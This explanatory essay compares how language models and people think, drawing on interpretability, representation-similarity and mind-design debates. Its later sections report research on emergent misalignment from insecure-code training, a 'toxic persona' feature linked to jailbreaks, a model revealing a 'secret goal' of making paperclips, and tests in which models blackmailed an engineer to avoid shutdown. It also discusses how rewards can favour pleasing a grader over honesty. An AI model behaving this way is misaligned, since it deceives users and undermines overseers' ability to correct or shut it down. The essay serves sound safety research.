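People describe how they calculated more reliably when they followed a method deliberately. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says they carried the 1 is usually right, and the 1 may still be on the page. A language model can also follow a method by writing out its working, because it reads the digits it has already written before it produces the next one. The same model may use the schoolbook method when it writes out its working, but combine estimates and last digits when it answers immediately.

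### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think that mixtures like this are typical of language models and make them unlike us. They argue that models have real forms of understanding, including concepts, knowledge of facts and a grasp of general principles such as the one behind modular addition. But a model can store an enormous number of mechanisms, and training does little to limit how many it develops, so good methods operate alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. Their combined effect determines the output, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

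When a model completes the earlier sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball", his name influences the answer. The words "plays" and "sport" also contribute, through a separate path that makes all sports more likely.

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations, and when they changed the represented state of a square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. It had a useful concept of the board, but it also had narrow rules, such as one that updated certain squares only if a player moved to square A4 while particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Towards the end of a game it seemed to rely less on this concept, possibly because simple rules are enough when few moves remain.

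Researchers can also separate some of these mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second group made a model much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

People also use shortcuts, often several at once. To add 36 and 59, you might add 60 and subtract 1, or remember that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but argue that humans can notice their shortcuts, override them, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think this search for simplicity is a large part of why we trust a person who understands something.

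Their reply identifies an important human ability, but it compares single answers from language models with the search for simplicity in science, which takes many people years of work. A person who answers 36 + 59 at once may not be searching for simplicity either. The clock network also shows that training can replace thousands of memorised answers with one principle, at least if it penalises large weights. The study of Claude's workspace, discussed in the previous section, found information that many parts of the model share, so the committee may be better coordinated than Beckmann and Queloz suggest.

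Logic provides a closer comparison. Suppose a model reads that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. It follows that some apples are institutions, but models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about fruit. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people's knowledge of the world also interferes with their judgements of validity. The mistake is therefore hardly a sign of alien processing, though it doesn't show that models and people use the same mechanisms.

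Beckmann and Queloz's practical warning is more convincing. A right answer is weaker evidence of how a model reached it if the model can store a vast number of memorised answers and shortcuts.

### Same answers, different representations

All the networks discussed so far added correctly, and many of them used similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that correct answers don't guarantee similar representations. Their proof is about networks with two layers that only multiply and add:

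output = W₂ × W₁ × input

The first layer turns the input into an activation, and the second turns the activation into an output. If we apply any reversible transformation to the activation and have the second layer undo it, the output stays the same.

Suppose two such networks add ordinary numbers. Network A copies both numbers into its activation and adds them. Network B first multiplies the first number by 10, and its second layer multiplies it by 0.1 before adding:

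| Sum | Activation in A | Activation in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 2 |
| 2 + 1 | (2, 1) | (20, 1) | 3 |
| 1 + 3 | (1, 3) | (10, 3) | 4 |

In network A, the sum closest to 1 + 1 is 2 + 1, but in network B it is 1 + 3. Someone who compared only nearest neighbours might think that the networks add in different ways. Networks with identical representations can also give different answers. For example, a third network could have the same activations as A but subtract the second number from the first.

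Braun and colleagues show how far this freedom goes by arranging the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. A network has much less freedom if it has to keep the errors caused by small changes to its weights as small as possible. For example, if the weight on the first number in the second layer is too high by 0.01, the output for 1 + 1 is wrong by 0.01 in network A and by 0.1 in network B. When a network has to minimise such errors, the task and the data determine which inputs it represents as similar. The same is true of networks with the smallest possible weights. Requiring a network to cope well with noisy inputs or generalise to new examples isn't enough to determine these similarities.

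This helps to explain why networks might converge even though they don't have to, since training often penalises large weights. But the exact results apply only to two-layer linear networks, and Braun and colleagues rely on simulations for other kinds. They also use "function" to mean a network's outputs, not the steps that produce them. The proof therefore shows that networks can match in their representations or their outputs without matching in both, while the card-sorting machines are a better example of different steps.

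### Do models agree on concepts but not on reasoning?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this kind of separation in 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the main comparison, they took 14 of the models and compared each pair using CKA, which scores how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar.

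Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They treat this point as the decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before it and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

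Neither number supports this conclusion very well. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while the trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison, so a high CKA can occur without learned concepts. The scores may also be inflated because the activations are wide and there were only 800 problems, an effect Gröger and colleagues found in other comparisons. Usama and Chang confirmed some of their other results with different measures, but they report the gap between earlier and later layers only in CKA.

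The low score after the decision is also hard to interpret. A model's last layers turn its activations into scores for the tokens in its own vocabulary, and different models often divide words into different tokens, so two models could reason identically and still have dissimilar activations at that stage. It is also unclear how low the score is, because Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison.

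They recorded each activation at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. If a model solves a problem by writing out its working, most of the reasoning hasn't happened yet at that point. CKA also compares representations, not the steps between them. To show that two models reason differently, researchers would have to trace those steps, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for addition.

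The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention over the whole text, which makes their activations less distinctive.

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods. They acknowledge that this is untested. It fits the finding that three language models add with similar helices, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the schoolbook method works just as well as the helical one.

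### What shared behaviour shows about mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues leave open how far similar behaviour requires similar mechanisms. Humans and language models learn very differently, which is one reason for caution. A model may need trillions of words, while a person learns a language from something like 10 to 100 million. Models trained on amounts closer to the human one have a much less impressive command of language. This suggests that people and models start with different tendencies, though they might still end up processing language in similar ways.

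Another reason is that we often compare models with an idealised human. Griffiths and colleagues describe experiments in which people learn and combine simple rules. Some people follow the rules exactly, while others use rules of thumb. Neural networks trained on many related tasks have matched this mixture better than purely symbolic models. If the same is true of arithmetic, then comparing Claude with the schoolbook method doesn't tell us how it differs from a person who adds in their head.

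Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence. They discuss a thought experiment by the linguist Philip Resnik, in which aliens learn to produce human language by reading everything people have ever written. Resnik asks why we should expect the processes in their brains to match ours. One possible answer is that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so systems that manage it are more likely to resemble each other. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, because language consists of very different subproblems, such as recognising sounds and working out grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to handle these problems together, and that separate researchers have found similar structures in models and in linguistic theory. They agree that researchers should test for convergence in mechanism rather than assume it.

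They mention a case that shows how much can depend on training. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, you move "can" to the front. A system that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "is the dog that barking can swim?" Researchers found that one type of network learned a rule of this kind, based on word order. Others later trained models on the same examples with a different objective, and these models learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure. Both rules give the same question for simple sentences such as "the dog can swim", so you can only tell which one a network has learned by testing it on more complicated sentences.

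Addition would allow a similar test. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is 10 too low, and can make this mistake only in sums that involve carrying. A system that combines the last digit with a poor estimate can be 10 too high or too low in any sum. For example, if it estimates 32 + 53 as 91, it will answer 95 instead of 85. Researchers could collect enough wrong answers from people who add in their heads and from models that answer immediately to check whether the two make the same kinds of mistakes.

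## How wide is the range of minds that training can produce?

Comparing mistakes in addition could show whether a model works like a person on one task, but it would reveal little about how different from us an artificial mind could be. The best-known answer to that broader question is a map that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008).

### A dot in a very large space

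Yudkowsky's map shows the space of possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot inside it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that are smarter than us but still people in some sense, and a region around the ellipse contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains all other possible minds.

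Yudkowsky inferred that "artificial intelligence" doesn't name one kind of thing, because it covers nearly every possible mind that isn't human. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells share some ancient molecular machinery. So he thought the question of what AIs will do has no single answer.

He supported this by counting the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There could be about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with some 300 billion digits. Any claim about all of these minds therefore has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. (A trillion bits is not much for a computer. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 takes up slightly more.) Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument, starts from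 a billion yes-or-no design choices. It adds that most minds might still have some property in common.

The count includes a great many strings of bits that don't describe a mind. It is also weaker evidence against universal claims than it seems. "No even number above 2 is prime" covers infinitely many cases and is true, because all of those numbers are divisible by 2. Someone who claims that all AI systems will behave in a certain way likewise needs a reason that applies to all of them. Yudkowsky thought that people often lack one and instead imagine what they would do in the machine's place. His warning is fair, and would be even if the space were much smaller.

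### Pope's thin surface

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, called the map extremely misleading because it shows which minds are possible, but not which ones people are likely to build.

A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball illustrates Pope's objection. The ball sits in three-dimensional space, but the paper takes up little of that space, and two numbers are enough to locate an ant on it. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold and the number of coordinates needed its intrinsic dimension. Pope argues that real data with many dimensions nearly always lie on thin surfaces like this, with vast gaps between them. He expects the same of the powerful minds that people could build in the near future.

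Pope argues that few learning processes work well, and that the successful ones resemble the brain's, learning mostly by prediction and a little by reward. Most of the researchers who developed them were only looking for something that handled language well. The choice of data is also limited, since most training text comes from people, much of it from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. He concludes that the minds we could build are more similar to each other and to us than the map suggests, and that they differ more because of their data than details such as the network's design.

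His most striking evidence is a network with nearly 30 million weights that researchers could train by varying only 40 numbers. The experiment comes from Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. They first trained all the weights of a network in the usual way and saved a copy after each pass through the data. Next they found the few directions in which the saved copies varied most. Then they went back to the original starting weights and trained again, but moved only along those directions. With two directions, for example, training would adjust only a and b in

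weights = starting weights + a × (direction 1) + b × (direction 2)

The restricted networks classified new pictures about as well as the ordinary ones:

| Network | Collection of pictures | Accuracy, all weights trained | Directions used | Accuracy, few directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 15 | 85.2% |
| VGG11 (28.5 million weights) | CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 40 | 70.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | 120 | 69.7% |

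Pope describes the 40-number network as a classifier for ImageNet, a large and varied collection of pictures. In the 2021 version of the study, ImageNet required 120 directions, and the network with 28.5 million weights sorted the smaller pictures of CIFAR-100. The discrepancy hardly matters to his argument, since 120 is also tiny compared with millions.

More importantly, Li and colleagues had to train all the weights before they could find the directions. Earlier researchers had picked directions at random, and with 7,982 of them ResNet8 reached only 58 to 70 per cent, depending on the method. So the result shows that one training run stays close to a thin surface, which we can describe once the run has happened. A run from different starting weights might follow another surface elsewhere. Pope's conclusion also requires separate runs to end up near each other.

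Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, come closer to testing this, because they compared the weights of more than 1,200 trained models. These included 500 vision networks of one design and 500 small add-ons, each of which adapts the language model Mistral-7B to a different task. Within each design, a few shared directions accounted for most of the variation between models, even when the models had learned from unrelated data. In simplified form,

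weights of a model = average weights + c₁ × (direction 1) + c₂ × (direction 2) + …

where the directions are the same for every model and the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on are its own.

This supports Pope's claim that trained networks occupy a small part of the available space. But Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's design may matter more than other influences on its weights, whereas Pope stresses the data. Their study can't settle that disagreement because they compared only networks of the same design, since they know of no way to compare these directions across designs. In addition, the Mistral add-ons would be similar in any case because they all modify the same trained model, although some of the other networks started from scratch.

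### Few dimensions can span long distances

Even if every mind we could build lay on a surface with few dimensions, some of them could be very different from each other. One number is enough to locate a station on the Trans-Siberian Railway, but the ends of the line are more than 9,000 kilometres apart. Locating a point inside a marble takes three numbers, though the marble is only a couple of centimetres across. To know how different minds could be, we need to know how far they can vary along each dimension as well as how many dimensions there are.

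The models in the study by Kaushik and colleagues share their directions but have different values of c₁ and c₂, and these differences make each model good at its own task and useless at another's. Small changes to a system can also have large effects. For example, reversing a single comparison makes a sorting machine put its cards in the opposite order.

Another gap in Pope's argument is that networks can resemble each other without resembling us. He cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of networks from different training runs without retraining them, which suggests that the networks represented things in similar ways. He says himself that this holds for networks with similar training, and the experiments did not include brains. The study described earlier, of people looking at photographs, did match networks with brains, and a simple rotation worked far better between two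 people than between a network and a person. The minds we build could therefore be very similar to each other and still differ from human minds.

Pope compares how brains and language models learn to argue that the minds training produces are closer to human minds. Both do learn a lot by prediction and some things by reward, but this description is very general and can fit processes that work differently. For example, insertion sort and merge sort both order cards by comparing and moving them, but they go through different steps.

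His remaining argument, that the training data is human, is his best. Training on human text encourages networks to learn human concepts, and the similarity studies suggest that they learn many of them. Whether they also learn human ways of thinking depends on what a network has to do to predict text.

### Is the fear of alien minds a counting mistake?

SE Gyges makes a more general objection to the map in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists sometimes count the ways to arrange the parts of a protein, point out that hardly any of them work, and wrongly conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. They assume that evolution picks each protein at random from all the possibilities, but selection keeps what works, and new proteins usually come from modified old ones. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so getting one from the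 other is fairly easy.

The No Free Lunch theorems in computer science can be misused in a similar way. They show that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. But the problems people want to solve aren't a random selection from all possible ones, so in practice some methods are much better than others.

Gyges thinks people who argue for AI doom make the same mistake when they infer from the size of mind space that a hostile or alien mind is likely. Developers start from existing systems and train new ones on data that mostly come from people, rather than drawing a system at random. The nearest equivalent to a random draw would be an untrained network with random weights, which produces only noise.

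This is a good answer to anyone who infers a probability directly from the count, and some of the later texts that Gyges quotes talk about a superintelligence with randomly generated goals. But in the more careful 2008 essay, Yudkowsky warned against claiming either that all minds do something or that none do, and neither warning assumes a random draw. Gyges accepts that the map could be read this modestly but suspects that its defenders retreat to that reading only when challenged.

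Gyges also argues that calling a good outcome "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only on the basis of a count. That goes too far, because someone could reach a similar conclusion from the fact that training rewards a network for its outputs, which many different processes could produce. They wouldn't have to treat these processes as equally likely, as the count of rules for a mind with ten concepts does, but they would need some account of which ones training favours.

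Counting possible minds can mislead us about which ones training will produce, because selection can favour the same result however many alternatives exist. In evolution, fast swimming favours the same shape in sharks and dolphins, though many other shapes were possible. But selection doesn't settle every feature, and sharks have gills while dolphins breathe air as their ancestors on land did. Training selects networks that predict text well. If a network needs the concept of betrayal for that, it will probably acquire it, even though many possible networks lack it. If several processes predict equally well, which one the network learns will depend on its design and on what is easiest to learn, and it may or may not be human-like.

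### Two readings of language models

Jacob Cannell has argued since 2015 that brains and deep neural networks are essentially the same kind of system, and he sees nothing alien about language models. Engineers often "distil" a network by training another one to reproduce its outputs. Cannell thinks that training on human text distils human brains in the same way. He adds that physics allows only a few efficient ways to process information, so brains and networks would tend to converge anyway. As evidence, he points out that language models have human biases and that their internal patterns resemble activity in the brain's language areas.

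One critic replied that this argument proves too much. A computer with unlimited power could make predictions by weighing every program that could have produced its data, giving shorter programs more weight. It would learn from the same data as we do and have the same aim of predicting them, but it obviously wouldn't think like a person. Cannell answered that such a machine would end up simulating human brains. The critic said that this still wouldn't make the machine as a whole human-like, and that seems right. A chess program that simulated Magnus Carlsen in order to beat him would contain a human player but also a lot of machinery that no human player has. Cannell can fairly say that real networks have limited resources, but then the argument depends on what those limits favour as well as on the data and the aim.

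*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post, makes the opposing case, mainly by arguing that predicting something well doesn't require working like it. For example, a programmer can work out in their head what a short Python program will print without translating each line into machine code and carrying out the instructions one by one, as a computer does. Similarly, the post argues, a language model doesn't have to work like the people who wrote its training text in order to predict that text. The argument covers only how a model chooses the next token, not longer reasoning in which a model writes down its steps.

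| | Cannell | The 2023 post |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text | Copies the processes in human brains | Teaches a model to predict the results of those processes |
| Human-like mistakes | Evidence of similar thinking | Expected from any two systems of about equal skill |
| Similarity to brain recordings | Evidence that the two converge | Evidence about language areas, and not about the whole of human thought |

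The point about distillation depends on what the text contains. Suppose we train a new machine on the insertion machine's finished piles. It has to learn to put cards in order, but it might do so by merging. If we train it on a record of the insertion machine's every move, it also has to predict the intermediate steps, so insertion is an obvious procedure to learn. Human text contains both kinds of example, since a worked long division shows most of the steps, while "She could tell he was lying" shows only a conclusion. So we should expect models to come closer to human methods where people write those methods down, at least when the models write out their reasoning too.

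One commenter replying to the post listed more than a dozen papers that compare language models with brain recordings, and said the evidence as a whole suggested fairly human-like meanings. The post's author replied that these papers compare models with the parts of the brain that handle language. Another commenter claimed more narrowly that models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, and said GPT-4 played chess more like a slightly drunk, blindfolded grandmaster short of time than like a careful beginner.

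That commenter also proposed training both people and a network to predict an unfamiliar but partly predictable sequence, then checking whether they make the same types of mistakes. This would be better than comparing them on English, where a model may have picked up human mistakes from the text. The author doubted that any comparison of mistakes could settle the matter without examining the mechanisms. Mistakes are weaker evidence than mechanisms, but they still count, because equal skill would be a poor explanation if two systems failed on the same unfamiliar items for hundreds of items in a row.

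Neither side had much evidence about mechanisms in 2023. The later work on addition in language models, discussed in the previous section, fits the post's claim better than Cannell's, because models trained on many explanations of the schoolbook method still don't seem to use it when they answer immediately. But that work covers only one task, and a person who answers immediately may not use the schoolbook method either.

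### A model trained on alien text

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* asks whether a transformer that an alien civilisation trained on its own internet would be more like the aliens or more like our own language models. The question is a way to separate the influence of the training data from that of the model's design. People who write about AI argued over it in 2026.

One of them bet on the other language models. A model can write a whole file of code token by token without getting tired or bored, and it begins each session with no memory except the notes it is given. No human programmer works like that, and presumably no alien programmer does either. Both models would also have learned the same mathematics and chemistry, since chemical reactions work the same way on every planet.

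An opponent emphasised the data. A network can learn to classify pictures correctly, but a network of the same design can also memorise randomly assigned labels, which teaches it nothing that helps with new pictures. So the design alone doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. If you describe a moral dilemma to a model trained on English, it can predict fairly well what a person would do, whereas the alien model couldn't because it would never have come across any people.

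The two sides are partly talking about different features:

| Feature of the alien model | Shared with our models? | Shared with the aliens? |
|---|---|---|
| Produces text one token at a time and never tires | Yes | Probably not |
| Has concepts of numbers and chemicals | Yes | Yes |
| Knows what counts as an insult among the aliens | No | Yes |
| Moves information between positions by attention | Yes | Probably not |

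A model's design mostly affects how it processes information, and its training data mostly affects its concepts. If so, the alien model would have alien concepts but process information much as we do. Our own models are closer to the reverse, with fairly human concepts but processing that differs from ours in at least some respects.

But the division isn't clean. The language models that added with circles had circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit base 10, the way people usually write numbers. Aliens with eight fingers might write numbers in base 8, and a model trained on their writing might have circles of 2, 4, 8 and 64 instead. That model would use circles because of its design and task, but the sizes of the circles would come from the data.

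In an earlier exchange, another of Cannell's critics asked him to imagine alien children who grow up in an orphanage on Earth with television and the internet. Cannell expected them to become more or less earthlings in alien bodies, because he thinks minds are mainly a product of culture. The critic expected them to be less human than we are but more human than a language model, and argued that Cannell's own points about similar learning algorithms and biases applied even more strongly to the children.

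### When training stops imitating people

Pope's argument from human data applies best to models that learn mostly by predicting text. Developers now also use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. If only the answer affects the score, training doesn't directly reward the model for reasoning as people do.

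When a model learns to reason through rewards for correct answers, its written reasoning can drift from ordinary language. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1-Zero in January 2025. The model had been trained this way without first studying worked examples, and it often switched languages while reasoning, which made it hard to follow. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this made the model slightly worse at its tasks. In the same year, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in its reasoning in ways that made little sense to a reader.

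The concepts may not have changed along with the words. Bilingual people switch languages while they think, without switching to concepts that nobody else has. The Gemma model that used "lack" for short answers had given an odd word a familiar meaning. Some of o3's words could be like that, or they could stand for something that has no ordinary name, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

The evidence about internal concepts is more indirect. Claude's training includes reinforcement learning, and the researchers who studied its workspace still found many familiar concepts, such as the unmentioned spider. But their method relied on the model's vocabulary, so it could have missed a concept that no longer matched any word in it. Researchers would learn more by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using methods that don't start from human words.

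Later training can also use concepts that a model already has. After Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. It had evidently connected the names with the human concept of that period. But this model was trained on examples, and prolonged reinforcement learning might change a model more.

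Even AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate, acquired many human chess concepts. A language model that learns to program through rewards starts with far more human material and keeps encountering it, because people designed the programming languages and named most of the functions it uses. That should limit how far its concepts drift from human ones. It limits the reasoning steps between those concepts much less, as long as the finished program passes its tests.

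## Do shared concepts reduce the danger from AI systems?

If an AI system keeps its human concepts as it becomes more capable, people can use those concepts to give it goals and to check what it represents. Its behaviour may also be easier to predict, since a system that learned from human text has learned how people of many kinds behave. However, a system with human concepts could still be dangerous.

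### Giving a system a goal

In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth wrote that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about the dangers of AI mostly because they disagree about whether human concepts translate into an AI system's concepts. Yudkowsky had written that the contents of a language model are probably "incredibly alien".

If Yudkowsky is right, a very powerful system told to keep humans alive would apply its own nearest category, and might replace us with something that fits this category but needs fewer resources. Better instructions wouldn't help, because the system couldn't represent what they mean. Wentworth says a 99 per cent chance of disaster would be reasonable in that case, but he gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is right. If human concepts do translate, he thinks the usual proposals for making AI safe, such as building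 systems that follow instructions as people mean them, could still work.

A translation might also exist but be very long. Suppose a system has 50,000 concepts and we want to pick out one with yes-or-no examples. Each example can at best halve the number of candidates, so 16 well-chosen examples would be enough (2¹⁶ = 65,536). But if the system has no concept of honesty, and we have to build one from a sequence of 100 of its other concepts, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ candidates and we need at least 1,561 examples. Real examples are much less informative, but the comparison shows how much it helps if the system already has the concept.

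*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna et al., 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to agree on concepts before they can agree on values. For example, a young child who confuses volume with height may disagree with an adult about how to share juice fairly, even though both want to be fair. The paper also describes two mistakes that better values wouldn't have prevented. An image classifier learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of people crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

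Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth that he expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well for things like electrons. He expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that has them. For example, a mind that never makes an effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by which of seven types of method work on them. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective.

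One commenter answered that anything that predicts humans has to represent what they value, just as it needs the concept of betrayal. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a system that predicts people's clumsy attempts to say what they want may do better if it works out what they mean. This is a good reason to expect language models to have concepts of human values, even reflective ones. But the commenter saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

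### Characters from the training data

Human concepts can also affect what a model learns from its training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

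In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause in the model's activations. They found one feature that was especially effective at steering the original model towards misaligned behaviour. In the model's training data, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, especially those with instructions to play a different character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

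In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Training on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers could also use such features to bring misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

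Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. Predicting text about people requires a model of what those people believe and want, so a language model first learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant to select and refine one character, the Assistant. They say we can predict what the model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would answer that way. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious than the average programmer, so a model trained on such code also becomes more malicious in other conversations.

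For instance, suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 1 per cent to it being a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, and a saboteur does so in 50 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur by 50. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters are equally likely to provide it, so the odds don't change.

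| Insecure answers in training | Chance of a saboteur if nobody asked for insecure code | Chance of a saboteur if the user asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1% |

Experimental results match the last column. When researchers train a model on the same insecure code but add a request for it to each prompt, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

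The calculation can't be literally right, though. If it were, the model would be certain after thousands of insecure answers that the Assistant is a saboteur, yet GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions normally. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as only updating probabilities. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven. Using the model's activations from before the harmful training, the researchers could partly predict which questions would be affected, so what the model has already learned seems to matter as well as the character the examples suggest.

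If the persona model is roughly right, developers can make an AI system safer by giving it better characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the early training data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malicious AIs made it behave worse.

But a concept that a model shares with us can also be a source of harmful behaviour, because human text includes villains. Researchers wrote the start of a reply in which Claude Opus 4 said it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model fill in the goal. It wrote "making paperclips", the standard example of a disastrous AI goal. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model had probably learned about such AIs from human text and written what one of them would say.

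### Knowing without caring

A system can understand what people want without caring whether they get it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes acted very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was going to shut them down. Blackmail requires understanding people well enough to know what someone wants to keep secret and what they would do to prevent its release, so the models' human concepts made this harm possible.

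In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. But he thinks training is more likely to turn a concept into a motive if the system acquires it early. (Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but wrote it in a personal capacity.) He contrasts AI training with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but it couldn't give our ancestors the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. It gave them other motives, such as a liking for sweet food. A language model, by contrast, already has the concept of honesty when developers start to reward honest answers, so there is something for the training to reinforce.

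This is a fair point, but the model has other human concepts that would fit the rewards at least as well. Suppose a grader judges answers to 1,000 questions, rewarding the honest answer in 990 cases and mistakenly rewarding a false one in the other 10. A model that tries to be honest gets 990 rewards, while one that tries to please the grader gets all 1,000. "Honest" and "what the grader wants to hear" are both familiar concepts, and the rewards slightly favour the wrong one. Having the right concept therefore helps only if the training examples distinguish it from its rivals.

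Another reply, from the persona model, is that training may select a whole character along with its motives. If a model learns that the Assistant is the kind of person who tells users about their mistakes even when it is awkward, it may also predict that the Assistant will be honest in situations that no grader has checked. Results on emergent misalignment suggest that models do generalise from one kind of behaviour to others in this way, but they show it mainly for bad behaviour. Also, a character who seems helpful in every example could be either kind or merely obedient.

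Yudkowsky told Wentworth that most of their disagreement probably concerned this problem. Even if an AI has a good enough concept of what its builders want, Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably make that concept its goal. Wentworth shares the doubt and puts more hope in techniques that would redirect a system's search process. Both therefore think that having human concepts wouldn't be enough, although they disagree about whether AI systems will have them.

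### When two versions of a concept come apart

Suppose a system does care about a concept, but its version differs slightly from ours, so that we disagree about roughly 100 out of 10,000 options. If the system picked an acceptable option at random, it would rarely choose one of those 100. But a system that looks for the best option may choose a disputed one much more often. The table shows how likely the system is to choose a disputed option when it considers a random sample and takes the one that scores highest on its own version of the concept.

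| Options considered | If disputed options score like the others | If disputed options score higher than the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Nearly 100% |

A longer search is therefore dangerous only if the disputed options tend to get high scores. Some won't, because the system may wrongly reject options we would like. But when the system overrates an option, the mistake raises its score, so a search for high scores also tends to find large mistakes.

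Adversarial images, such as the slightly altered apple that a classifier labels a toaster, are the best-known example. To see why such small changes can work, imagine a classifier that multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "toaster". Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. If we change each number in the picture by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score, the score goes up by

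150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

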